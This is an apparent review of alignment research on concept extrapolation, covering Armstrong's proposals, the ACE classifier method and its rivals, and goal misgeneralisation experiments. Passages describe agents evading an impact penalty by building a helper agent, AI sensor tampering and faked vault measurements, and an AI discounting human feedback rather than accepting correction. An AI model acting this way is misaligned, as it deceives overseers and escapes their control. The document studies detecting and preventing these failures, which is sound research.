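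Suppose the AI has to act before anyone can answer. The next table gives invented scores for four ways of dividing its resources between people and videos. The video score rises in proportion to its share of resources, while each extra unit given to people helps them less than the last. The average treats both candidates as equally likely.

| Share spent on people | Score if people matter | Score if videos matter | Average | Worst case | Product |
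|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 30 | 80 | 55 | 30 | 2,400 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| All | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the average makes only videos, while one that maximises the worst case spends two thirds of its resources on people. The last column uses Armstrong's suggestion of adding the logarithms of the two rewards, which ranks the plans in the same order as multiplying the rewards. Under this rule the AI spends one third of its resources on people, which Armstrong observed would produce a lot of videos but also a lot of happy people.

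Using the average has the advantage of taking into account what the AI knows. If the AI were 95% sure that people mattered, it would spend all its resources on them. The worst-case rule ignores these probabilities, so the AI would still spend a third on videos that almost certainly nobody wants.

The result also depends on the scales, as it does when combining one person's preferences. Doubling the scores for people would make both rules favour spending one third on them, while adding 100 to every video score would change the product rule's result to two thirds.

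No rule of this kind works well if the candidates are opposites. If every plan that scores 5 under one candidate scores −5 under the other, a plan's lower score is never above zero, and the AI does best by achieving nothing that counts under either candidate. Armstrong accepted this in the interview. A universe can contain both paperclips and flourishing people, but a goal of extreme suffering is very hard to combine with a goal of happiness. He called conservative combination a placeholder rather than a full method, and imagined judging candidates by several criteria at once.

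Some methods fix an AI's degree of caution in advance, but Armstrong thought the AI should become more cautious as its reward splinters further. For example, it could treat "prevent slavery" as a loose requirement in familiar conditions and grow warier of anything with the usual features of slavery as conditions became less familiar.

### Avoiding the ambiguous region

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), Armstrong uses the novelist Douglas Adams's example of an animal bred to want to be eaten. Once the animal exists, eating it seems better than eating one that wants to live. It is less clear whether anyone should breed such an animal, and growing meat in a vat avoids the question. Armstrong proposed an automatic penalty for situations where the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer hold. This is why the 2019 agenda gives such situations a slightly negative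 value.

One reader argued that the penalty follows from how optimisation works. Suppose 100 strange futures are all worth 0, but the AI overestimates one by 50 and underestimates another by 50. It will bring about the overrated future and never the underrated one. On this view, an AI should guess low when in doubt, and might not need a separate penalty if it kept track of its full uncertainty. Asked four years later whether he agreed, Armstrong said he believed he did.

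Another reader asked why the present should get special treatment, and whether we would want to change a world where everyone lived happily but nobody could conceive of liberty. Armstrong replied that he was trying to synthesise the values of actual people, so their current values had a special place. The reader accepted that such cases were ambiguous and that some bias towards the status quo was justified.

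An AI also can't always avoid the ambiguity. For example, a police AI with the old definition of death will face it if surgeons are already transplanting hearts.

In a research agenda for AI safety, Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that unfamiliar situations are inevitable and that nobody can design or learn a reward function in advance that will be right in all of them. An agent should therefore detect its uncertainty and act cautiously, for example by asking for help. Researchers have studied this kind of detection widely in image classification but less in agents, where Plaut thinks the risks are greatest.

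### Choosing an extension

Sometimes people have to choose how to interpret the goal. Franklin and colleagues point out that much of a parliament's legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise.

The result depends on what the chooser extends to new situations. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* contrasts a definition given by pointing at examples with the distinction that separates those examples from everything else. If all the dogs in one place are black and nothing else there is, colour is enough to pick them out. But using colour to identify dogs in the wider world would mean counting black rocks as dogs and excluding white poodles.

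The order of the steps may matter too. An AI could extend someone's everyday values and then fit them to their meta-preferences, or it could start with the meta-preferences. Armstrong told Filan that nobody knew which approach would work better, and that some might fail immediately. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith stresses that it is important for AIs to be able to do the kind of philosophy people do. Wei Dai proposed something similar in response to the 2019 agenda.

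### Preserving what is normal

A reward learned in training does not account for any feature that never varied in the training data. If an AI learns to tell happy people from sad ones, its reward gives it no reason to avoid replacing them all with happy-looking robots, because every example in its training was human.

In 2020 Armstrong suggested adding a measure of how normal a state is. If the AI's model gives a state e the probability Q(e), then:

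R_M(e) = log Q(e)

This is 0 for a certain state and becomes more negative as states become less likely. Armstrong combined it with the training reward R as follows:

(max R − R(e)) × log Q(e)

Here max R is the highest reward in training. Since log Q is never positive, the best possible score is 0. In the next table, rewards run from 0 to 10 and the logarithms are to base 10.

| State | R | Q | Armstrong's formula | R plus Armstrong's formula | R plus log Q |
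|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are fairly happy | 6 | 1 in 10 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| People are very happy | 9 | 1 in 100 | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| Happy-looking robots have replaced people | 10 | 1 in a billion | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The robots score highest under Armstrong's formula. Their state is extremely unusual, but it already earns the maximum reward, so max R − R is zero and so is the penalty. The formula therefore allows the kind of case it was meant to prevent.

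Armstrong's post also offers the alternative R + α × (max R − R) × log Q, where α is a positive constant. The table uses α = 1, but the robots would win with any value because max R − R is zero for them, which makes their penalty zero. For the same reason, it wouldn't help to set a lower limit on log Q, as Armstrong also suggested, to keep it from being minus infinity for impossible states. Grouping similar worlds together wouldn't help either.

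A simple sum, R + α × log Q, which isn't in Armstrong's post, would penalise the robots. Whether the penalty is large enough to rank them below the very happy people depends on α. If α were 0.1, the robots would still score higher, by 9.1 to 8.8.

Armstrong also suggests including robots in the training data as bad examples. This works better because it lowers R itself, but it covers only the replacements somebody has thought of.

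Armstrong was more worried that the method would be too restrictive. If time is one of the features, every moment after training is abnormal. People who lack a trait that everyone in the training data shared would also lower the score. He suggested letting chosen features vary freely. For example, designers of a medical AI could let digestion and brain activity vary separately, then tell the AI to focus on the brain. But each feature allowed to vary creates new ways to go wrong, and someone has to know which features matter.

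*AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* outlines a project to study this in simple simulated worlds. The simulated people usually eat the sushi they order and seldom let vases smash. An agent with some other task, such as cleaning, would learn from these patterns which side effects to avoid. Armstrong expected it to be far too cautious at first, like an AI surgeon that hurts patients so that they feel as much pain as people usually do after an operation. The next step would be to make the agent less cautious while keeping most of the protection. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* discusses a related idea, in which an AI learns a simple but conservative concept of smiling faces that excludes tiny molecular smiley faces.

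### Power and reward signals

Armstrong applied concept extrapolation to attainable utility preservation, the method that tries to limit an AI's power. The method compares what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing, then adds up the differences over a set of goals:

penalty = Σ |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|

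Suppose an agent could score 5 on each of three goals if it did nothing, and 9, 8 and 9 if it seized a factory. Its penalty for seizing the factory would be 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. Armstrong found that an agent could avoid this kind of penalty by building a second agent. For example, the second agent could seize the factory while keeping the first agent's scores at 5, so the penalty would be 0. The method's developer later argued that measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal should rule out such workarounds.

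Although the AI may be confused in this case, almost anyone would say that a machine the agent builds to serve it adds to its power, so asking one person could settle the question. The AI could also be cautious and limit both its own abilities and those of anything it builds. To do either, the AI must first have thought of the broader concept of power.

Wireheading raises the same problem. Suppose an AI's reward rises as a network of sensors reports less carbon dioxide. The AI could increase its reward by cleaning the air, as intended, or by tampering with the sensors. Armstrong told Filan that the wireheading explanation, in which the reward is for the sensor readings themselves, always fits the training data perfectly. He believed, but had not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would also find the intended explanation fairly easily, because it fits the data much better than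 explanations based on stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

Caution alone is a poor defense against wireheading because false readings are easy to produce. An AI that averaged the two goals might do nothing but tamper with sensors, just as the AI in the earlier example made only videos. Armstrong hoped to exclude wireheading altogether by finding a formula for it, and he gave a 40% chance that a good enough one exists. He thought that wireheading captures a small part of the universe, such as a sensor, while the real goal concerns a much larger part. But size won't always distinguish the two. A museum may want to preserve one small painting, and the cameras that watch it could take up more space than the painting.

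### Necessary and almost sufficient?

In *Concept extrapolation key posts*, Armstrong calls concept extrapolation "necessary and almost sufficient" for aligning AI. His case that it is necessary builds on his argument that even a low-impact AI needs some human values. People can give examples of safe and dangerous behaviour, but definitions that separate the safe examples from the dangerous ones fail in more general situations, so the AI has to extend the concepts beyond the examples.

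Armstrong also gave his personal view that skill in handling splintering, along with some basic information about human values, would be enough to align even very powerful AIs.

Franklin and colleagues support their claim that concept extrapolation is necessary with examples instead of experiments. Because they define concept extrapolation as the response to splintering, anyone who accepts that splintering happens everywhere must accept that some response is needed. It doesn't follow that the AI has to supply it, and in their own example, doctors updated the definition of death. The primer also recommends retraining systems on new data and testing them regularly under varied conditions, but both depend on someone knowing the right answers in the new cases.

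Shah agreed that any realistic safe AI would contain some information about human values, but considered this a weak conclusion, since even the language model GPT-3 contained plenty. He saw no need for an AI to know how people's values extend to every exotic philosophical case. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

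These objections reduce the number of concepts an AI has to extend, but not to zero. For instance, Shah's personal assistant still has to recognise true and useful information when the choice is between two AI designs that nobody understands.

Soares disputed the claim that the approach was sufficient. He feared a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. Armstrong answered that his approach was meant to update an AI's reward function whenever its model of the world changed, so that its alignment would change as its abilities grew. Soares thought that getting an AI to ask about ambiguous data was worth doing but shallow, because it didn't explain how to make a very capable AI pursue a chosen concept at all.

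In the same exchange, Rob Bensinger argued that making image classifiers cautious and aligning a general AI are different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Rebecca Gorman agreed that alignment was more than a larger version of today's problems, but argued that researchers still needed a smaller version to start on. She hoped some of the methods would carry over.

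Soares's objection is a serious challenge to the "almost sufficient" claim. Armstrong's argument depends on the AI acting on the reward function it is extending. Training may instead produce an agent with a policy but no separate reward function, and extending a reward function that the agent does not use would not change its behavior.

### When a good extension exists

Filan asked Armstrong when concepts can be extended at all. Armstrong said it was easiest when the older concepts approximated a simple underlying reality, as in much of physics. Relativity changed the concept of energy slightly, but the continuity is clear. By contrast, the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successors in modern physics, though the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

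Human values are not fragments of one simple theory, so Armstrong couldn't rely on the same explanation for them. He knew of no theory showing that extending them must succeed or must fail. He thought it could succeed, partly because the judgements that all humans would make about every realistic short situation contain only a finite amount of information. But finite information can still be extended in many ways, and Armstrong saw the difficulty of extending it safely as a question for experiments.

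A concept may also have more than one extension. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the quantity physicists use and the feeling of being hot or cold. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is mostly clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, people might have to redraw that line. Armstrong suspected that if people discarded the idea of legal equality and rebuilt it from their feelings about fairness, they might end up with something quite different.

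Armstrong therefore wanted one of a family of adequate extensions, and told Filan that there was no "true essence of human value" to find. The primer he co-wrote is less careful, because its conclusion describes value extrapolation as inferring the "true underlying reward function" from limited data, which would mean there is one to discover. If his account in the interview is right, more data can rule out bad extensions but may never single out a correct one.

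An AI also doesn't always have to pick one interpretation of its goal. Armstrong noted that most people have no fixed exchange rate between the *Mona Lisa* and human lives. Most of the rates they might settle on still lead to a world with both art and living people, so an AI that balanced those rates should avoid the worst outcomes.

Filan also asked about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. Armstrong saw it as extending the familiar human concept of a well-intentioned assistant to a superhuman machine. He thought of the usual approaches as removing an AI's goal and installing a new one. Concept extrapolation instead gives the AI a process for updating its goal as it learns, and in retrospect these updates should look like ordinary learning from evidence. Human feedback then counts as evidence about the goal, and is reliable when it points towards what people really value.

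The difference matters when the AI and its users disagree. A corrigible AI would let people change its goal even if it thought they were mistaken. An AI that treats feedback as evidence could decide the feedback was unreliable and carry on, so people could correct it only if it already had a good idea of when to trust them.

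## Training classifiers to produce rival readings of the same labels

An AI must generate both interpretations of its goal before it can choose between them. Aligned AI first worked on this step with image classifiers, which are simpler than agents but face the same kind of ambiguity. Thomas and Eli, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, describe the company's starting point, the lion and husky problem. Suppose every lion in a classifier's training photographs is in a desert and every husky is in snow. The labels "lion" and "husky" then fit the backgrounds as perfectly as they fit the animals. A photograph of a husky in a desert would show which of the two the classifier had learned, but the training data contains none.

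This is a complete spurious correlation. It is spurious because the background predicts the label without being what people meant by it, and complete because the labelled data contain no exceptions. Many methods for dealing with spurious correlations rely on exceptions, for example by giving extra weight to the few lions in snow, so they don't work when there are none.

Ordinary training produces one classifier, which tends to rely on whichever feature is easiest for the network to learn. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues note that this "simplicity bias" can be so extreme that a network uses only the simplest feature, even when others predict the label equally well. Training several networks separately doesn't solve the problem, because they share the same bias.

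### Happy faces

In 2022 Aligned AI introduced HappyFaces, a public test of this problem, in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled pictures, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. A second set has no labels and includes all four combinations of expression and word. From these, an algorithm has to produce one classifier that reads expressions and another that reads text, without being told that these are the two features. A third set, with equal numbers of each combination, is used to test the classifiers.

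Armstrong told Filan that he used pictures like these as a toy model of wireheading. An AI whose reward depends on pictures labelled "happy" might gain the ability to change the writing on them. It would then need to know whether its reward was meant to depend on that writing.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures on which the two concepts conflict, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the algorithm sees fewer examples of the conflict. The company's eventual aim was an algorithm that would need only one such picture, or could even generate one itself.

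HappyFaces has two measures of success. One is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test pictures right, and the other is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. At launch, the company's own unpublished method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903. These scores are less impressive than they look, because scoring 0.75 takes almost no skill. Two classifiers that both read the text would average 0.75 by getting every text question and half of the expression questions right.

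One reader thought the task was a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and use the labelled pictures to identify two of those groups. There are two ways to match the other two groups to "happy" and "sad", and each gives one of the two classifiers. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win. It also works only if the four most obvious groups are the right ones, and an algorithm might sort faces by age instead.

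Another discussion was about whether it would be cheating to crop each picture to separate the face from the text, since the person cropping would have to use their own knowledge of which features matter. The same reader pointed out that a customer buying a safety system would want its engineers to use that knowledge. The company agreed, and said it meant the method to supplement a carefully engineered system and help the engineers when a feature splintered unexpectedly.

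### How ACE works

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) present the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, and describe it in a footnote as "patent pending". In their experiments, ACE trains a neural network with two outputs, called heads. Each head gives its own probability that an image's label is 1 rather than 0.

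For each labelled image, each head receives the usual loss of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when P is 0.9 and about 0.69 when P is 0.5. This part of the training makes both heads fit the labels but does not push them to differ.

The unlabelled data provides that reason. Two heads can disagree about an image in two ways, which Daniels and colleagues call disagreement groups. In group (0,1), the first head outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, and in group (1,0) the outputs are reversed. The designer chooses a lower bound on the mix rate, meaning the smallest share of unlabelled images on which the concepts are likely to conflict.

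Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled images and the bound is 0.1. ACE then assumes that at least 100 images belong to the disagreement groups, and by default it splits them evenly, with 50 in each. A training step works like this:

1. Calculate the probability that each image belongs to each group. If the heads give an image probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for label 1, it belongs to group (0,1) with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and to group (1,0) with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
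2. Select the 50 images with the highest probabilities for each group. This is the "top-k" step, with k equal to 50.
3. Treat the group's answers as the correct labels for those images. These are called pseudo-labels because no person supplied them. If our image is among the 50 for group (0,1), its loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.8, or about 0.58.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the average loss in each group, along with the loss on the labelled data.

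If the heads' probabilities for our image moved to 0.1 and 0.9, its loss would fall to about 0.21. Training therefore pushes the heads to disagree more confidently on the images where they already disagreed most, while the unselected images add nothing to this loss. Repeating the step can turn small initial differences between the heads into two distinct concepts.

In practice, the network processes images in batches and selects from each batch separately. The image experiments used batches of 64 unlabelled images, so with a bound of 0.1 and an even split, the network selects three images per group.

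Early in training, the heads' disagreements may mean little, so ACE starts with a bound of 0 and raises it in equal steps to the chosen value. In the experiments, this schedule greatly improved results when the final bound was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, but helped only modestly when the final bound was 0.1.

The even split can also cause trouble when one kind of disagreement is rare. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one kind of disagreement between hair colour and gender accounts for 49% of the unlabelled images and the other for only 1%. With 1,000 images, ACE would need 50 images from a group that has about 10. For unbalanced data, a variant of ACE selects the 100 most probable disagreements, regardless of kind.

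### Why the heads might find human concepts

Two heads could fit the labelled data by mixing the features. On the lion and husky photographs, for instance, both could start by using animal and background together. The boundary between their answers would then run through the middle of the conflicting photographs, such as huskies in deserts.

ACE pushes the heads towards confident answers on the selected images, which moves each boundary away from them and into the gaps between clusters of similar images. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts tend to lie in these gaps too. They support this with the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea behind Wentworth's work on when two agents must share a concept. The assumption is reasonable for lions and deserts, which form clear clusters, but less obviously so for concepts such as fairness or consent, where people often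 disagree about the cases in between.

### Choosing settings without the answers

Researchers usually decide when to stop training, and which settings to use, by testing a model on held-out labelled data. A complete correlation makes this test useless, because a classifier that looks only at backgrounds gets a perfect score. Some earlier work used labels from the new setting instead, but the method is supposed to work without them.

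Daniels and colleagues hold back some labelled and some unlabelled data, and choose the model with the lowest total loss on both. For ACE, this total predicted test accuracy almost perfectly. But lower loss on the labelled data alone tended to go with more test errors.

### Two rival methods

Two other groups developed similar methods around the same time. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn introduced DivDis, which also trains several heads on one network. Their example has cows on grass and camels on sand. They considered just making the heads give different answers, but a head that always contradicts another on new images may be using the same feature in reverse.

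DivDis instead minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled images, so that knowing one head's answer helps as little as possible to predict the other's. Armstrong used the same measure to test whether a brain state stands for something in the world. A head could also achieve this independence by giving every unlabelled image the same answer, so a second term in the loss prevents that.

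D-BAT, a method from Pagliardini and colleagues, trains an ordinary classifier first, then trains a second one to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first as much as possible on unlabelled images. If the first classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.8, they disagree with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. Unlike ACE, D-BAT applies this loss to every unlabelled image.

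D-BAT is based on worst-case reasoning. Nobody knows the right answers in the new setting, but the correct classifier must be among those that fit the labelled data. Whichever of these disagrees most with the first classifier therefore shows how wrong the first could be. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both classifiers together was unstable, so they train them one after the other.

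Each method makes an assumption about how often the concepts conflict. The next table illustrates this by showing the penalty the two heads would still receive on unlabelled data if they had already learned the right concepts and were each 99% sure of every answer. It assumes that each concept divides the images evenly and that both kinds of disagreement are equally common. The scales differ between columns, so the numbers are only comparable within a column.

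| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DivDis favours the right concepts when they conflict on half of the images, and D-BAT does so when they conflict on all of them. At other mix rates, the heads in each method can lower their penalty by moving away from the right concepts. ACE favours the right concepts whenever the mix rate is at or above its bound. Below the bound, it has to select some images on which the concepts agree, and it then penalises the heads for agreeing on them.

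Daniels and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for two concepts. They also show that the best mix rate for DivDis changes when a concept divides the images unevenly. In one version of the CelebA data, the best rate was 75% rather than 50%.

The proof shows only that the right concepts get the lowest possible loss, and other answers may get it too. Ordinary training has the same property, because its loss doesn't depend on the unlabelled data. A bound far below the true mix rate is therefore valid but weak. If the concepts conflict on 750 of 1,000 images and ACE selects only 100, the heads can still make many mistakes on the other 650 conflicting images.

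### Picking one of the readings

Once training has produced two classifiers, someone has to choose between them. Lee and colleagues label the images on which the two differ most, then keep the classifier that gets more of them right. One label was enough in a test with pictures that combined a handwritten digit and a vehicle. On two harder sets of photographs, DivDis with four extra labels did better than two ways of retraining an ordinary classifier with 128.

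People can sometimes choose between the heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues used a standard technique to highlight the parts of a training picture that each head relied on. One head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so anyone who knew the labels were meant to describe the vehicle could pick the second head.

As with the collapsed lungs, one answer about a picture on which the readings conflict shows which reading to use in every similar case. A system that only flagged unfamiliar pictures and asked for their labels would learn much less from the same answer.

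Thomas and Eli liked the focus on unfamiliar situations but, like Soares, didn't see how to get a deep learning system to pursue the chosen goal. The classifier experiments don't address this doubt, but in 2023 Armstrong and colleagues also used ACE in a game-playing agent.

### Six datasets and five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with complete correlations:

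| Dataset | One concept | The concept that matches it in the labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Grid | Horizontal position of a point | Vertical position |
| FashionMNIST-MNIST | Top or bottoms | Digit 0 or 1 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Car or truck | Digit 0 or 1 |
| Waterbirds-CC | Waterbird or land bird | Water or land in the background |
| CelebA-CC | Blond or dark hair | Woman or man |
| MultiNLI-CC-Binary | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Whether there are negation words |

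The researchers set the mix rate of the unlabelled data to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran each combination three times. They scored the methods by average accuracy on both concepts, compared with ordinary training. Because they used the test labels to match each head to a concept, the experiment measured how well the methods find rival readings but didn't test whether anyone could choose between them.

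The results closely matched the theory. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the best method at mix rates of 50% and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis had its own best results at 50%, and D-BAT had its own at 100%.

D-BAT often did badly for another reason. Its second classifier is meant to find the other concept by disagreeing with the first, which requires the first to have learned one concept without the other. When both concepts are about equally easy to learn, the first classifier learns a mixture of them, and disagreeing with it doesn't lead the second to either concept.

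No single version of ACE did best in every case, so its advantage depends on choosing a suitable bound. DivDis and D-BAT have an assumption about the mix rate built into their losses, whereas a user of ACE can change the bound to suit the data. But the user has to know the approximate mix rate, which the unlabelled data doesn't come with.

Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the mix rate. They train ACE with many bounds and look at the loss on held-back data, which should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, and then rise. The signal was very strong on the artificial pictures they tried and moderately strong on real photographs. They still needed a threshold for how much of a rise was too much. They admit that their threshold was ad hoc and that they used the true mix rates and test results to set it. The procedure also requires many training runs.

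### When the labelled data contains exceptions

Most real correlations are incomplete, so Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, in which some labelled birds appear on the "wrong" background. The heads still received only bird labels. The table shows the percentage of test images each method classified correctly. The worst group is whichever combination of bird and background a method classified least accurately.

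| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Backgrounds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |

ACE with the higher bound came first on all three measures, but its lead over DivDis on birds is small. For the worst group, the lead is 3.2 points, less than the reported variation of 8.1 points between DivDis's results. ACE's lead on backgrounds is clearer, at nearly 18 points. That lead matters for concept extrapolation because the second reading must also be accurate, in case it is the one people meant.

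On the worst group, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did barely better than ordinary training, so the choice of bound mattered more here than the choice between ACE and DivDis. D-BAT's results varied widely between runs. When the researchers gave one classifier bird labels and the other background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, probably because its first classifier had learned a cleaner concept for the second to disagree with.

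### Detecting false measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering detection, a problem closer to AI safety. Suppose several sensors report whether a diamond is still in its vault. An AI guarding the vault could keep the diamond safe, or it could let a thief take the diamond and make every sensor report that it is still there. People who see only the sensor readings can't tell these outcomes apart.

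The benchmark has easy cases, in which the measurements are always accurate, and hard cases, in which an AI may have tampered with them. In the easy cases, "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors indicate it is safe" are completely correlated. ACE can learn both readings from the easy cases and use the unlabeled hard cases to separate them.

Tampering produces only one kind of disagreement, because an AI has no reason to falsify the measurements when the outcome is good. The researchers therefore used only the group in which the outcome is bad but the measurements look good. This also means that no person has to tell the heads apart, since the head that answers "no" in these cases must be the one that tracks the real outcome.

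They tested ACE with small language models on two of the benchmark's datasets, "Diamond in a Vault" and "Generated Stories", and repeated each test eight times. The score was the probability that a method would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. ACE scored higher than DivDis on both datasets, and the gap was larger on the stories.

A method from the benchmark's creators still performed best. It trains a simple detector, or probe, on cases where the measurements contradict each other. It scored 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within about 0.01 of that on the diamond task but was further behind on the stories.

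The probe has the advantage of using contradictory measurements as evidence of failed tampering, as when an AI fools two sensors but misses the third. This evidence may not always be available. ACE doesn't use it, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE might help with an AI that is good enough at tampering never to leave such traces, though they did not test that case. About 10% of the outcomes were fake successes, which happens to match the bound of 0.1 that they used for ACE.

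### Dependence on the data and the network

Researchers outside Aligned AI have found that methods of this kind are fragile. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied DivDis and D-BAT on the pictures of digits and vehicles. Each method worked best at the mix rate its loss favours, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Adjusting the strength of the disagreement loss or adding more classifiers didn't make up for this.

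The choice of network mattered almost as much. On two standard image datasets, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both. A network that ranked third on a popular image recognition test failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues took two kinds of network and found a shortcut that each tended to learn. They then built two sets of unlabelled images, each of which always contradicted one shortcut and was neutral about the other. With D-BAT, the accuracies were:

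| Unlabelled images contradict | Simpler network (MLP) | Image network (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet18's shortcut | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so each network succeeded only when the unlabelled data exposed its own shortcut.

Benoit and colleagues also proved that disagreement alone can't guarantee a useful result. For any N unlabelled images, there are always 2N − 1 classifiers that fit the labelled data and agree with each other on no more than half of the unlabelled images, yet do no better than guessing. With 1,000 images, there are 1,999 such classifiers. In practice, finding the right reading depends on the network's tendency to learn some features rather than others.

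These experiments came before the ACE paper and did not include ACE. ACE's adjustable bound makes it less dependent on one mix rate, but Daniels and colleagues used a single type of network for all the photographs and another for text, so their results don't show whether ACE is less sensitive to the choice of network. They do acknowledge a closely related limit, that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant as long as they still fit the labelled data. On the lion and husky photographs, one head might classify a new image differently from the other because the image is blurred. A person could then reject both readings, but ACE would not produce a third.

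The experiments also used only two heads, although labels often fit more than two concepts. The number of disagreement groups grows quickly with the number of heads, from 2 groups with two heads to 6 with three and 1,022 with ten. Splitting a batch of 64 images evenly would soon leave less than one image per group.

### Larger datasets and other approaches

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tested these ideas on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They also developed a method that needs no separate unlabelled data. It makes the classifiers disagree about training images that they find hard. The next table gives the accuracy of five classifiers whose predictions the researchers averaged:

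| Method | Unusually difficult photographs | Drawings and other renditions | Slightly corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classifiers trained separately | 39.9% | 46.3% | 75.7% |
| DivDis | 36.3% | 41.8% | 77.2% |
| D-BAT | 37.8% | 45.2% | 77.2% |
| Disagreement on hard training images | 43.0% | 48.7% | 77.3% |

DivDis and D-BAT did worse than separate training on the first two kinds of image and slightly better on the third. The comparison is somewhat unfair to D-BAT, because the researchers trained all its classifiers at once, which D-BAT's creators had found unstable. ImageNet also has no complete correlation for the methods to resolve, so the results are better evidence of how forced disagreement harms performance than of how well the methods find rival concepts. The new method, by contrast, can't resolve a complete correlation. If every lion in the training data is in a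 desert, even the hardest training image contains no evidence that lions and deserts are different things.

A different approach looks for features that predict the label in the same way everywhere. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) studied one such method, invariant risk minimisation, on text. The method needs no data from the new setting, but it needs at least two labelled datasets, and the shortcut's reliability must differ between them. In one experiment, the shortcut matched the label 70% of the time in one dataset and 90% in the other, and the method learned to ignore it.

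When the researchers reversed the shortcuts in the test data, the method beat ordinary training in all nine of their main comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. Its accuracy on familiar data was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower, because it discarded a feature that was still useful there.

This approach can't separate lions from deserts if they always appear together, since the background is then as reliable as the animal in every set. It also selects automatically which feature to keep. That helps when the intended feature is the stable one, but HappyFaces is deliberately ambiguous about whether people want a classifier for expressions or for text. ACE keeps both readings, so a person can choose between them.

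## Testing whether agents and language models extend goals as intended

An agent that learns the wrong interpretation of its reward acts on it, rather than just giving wrong answers as a classifier would. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They thought it might be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

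This can happen only if the training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and some proxy goal matches the reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

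In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still ran to the corner. In another, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This was a failure only if the designers cared about the line's shape rather than its color, and nothing in the training could have shown the agent that they did.

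A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless.

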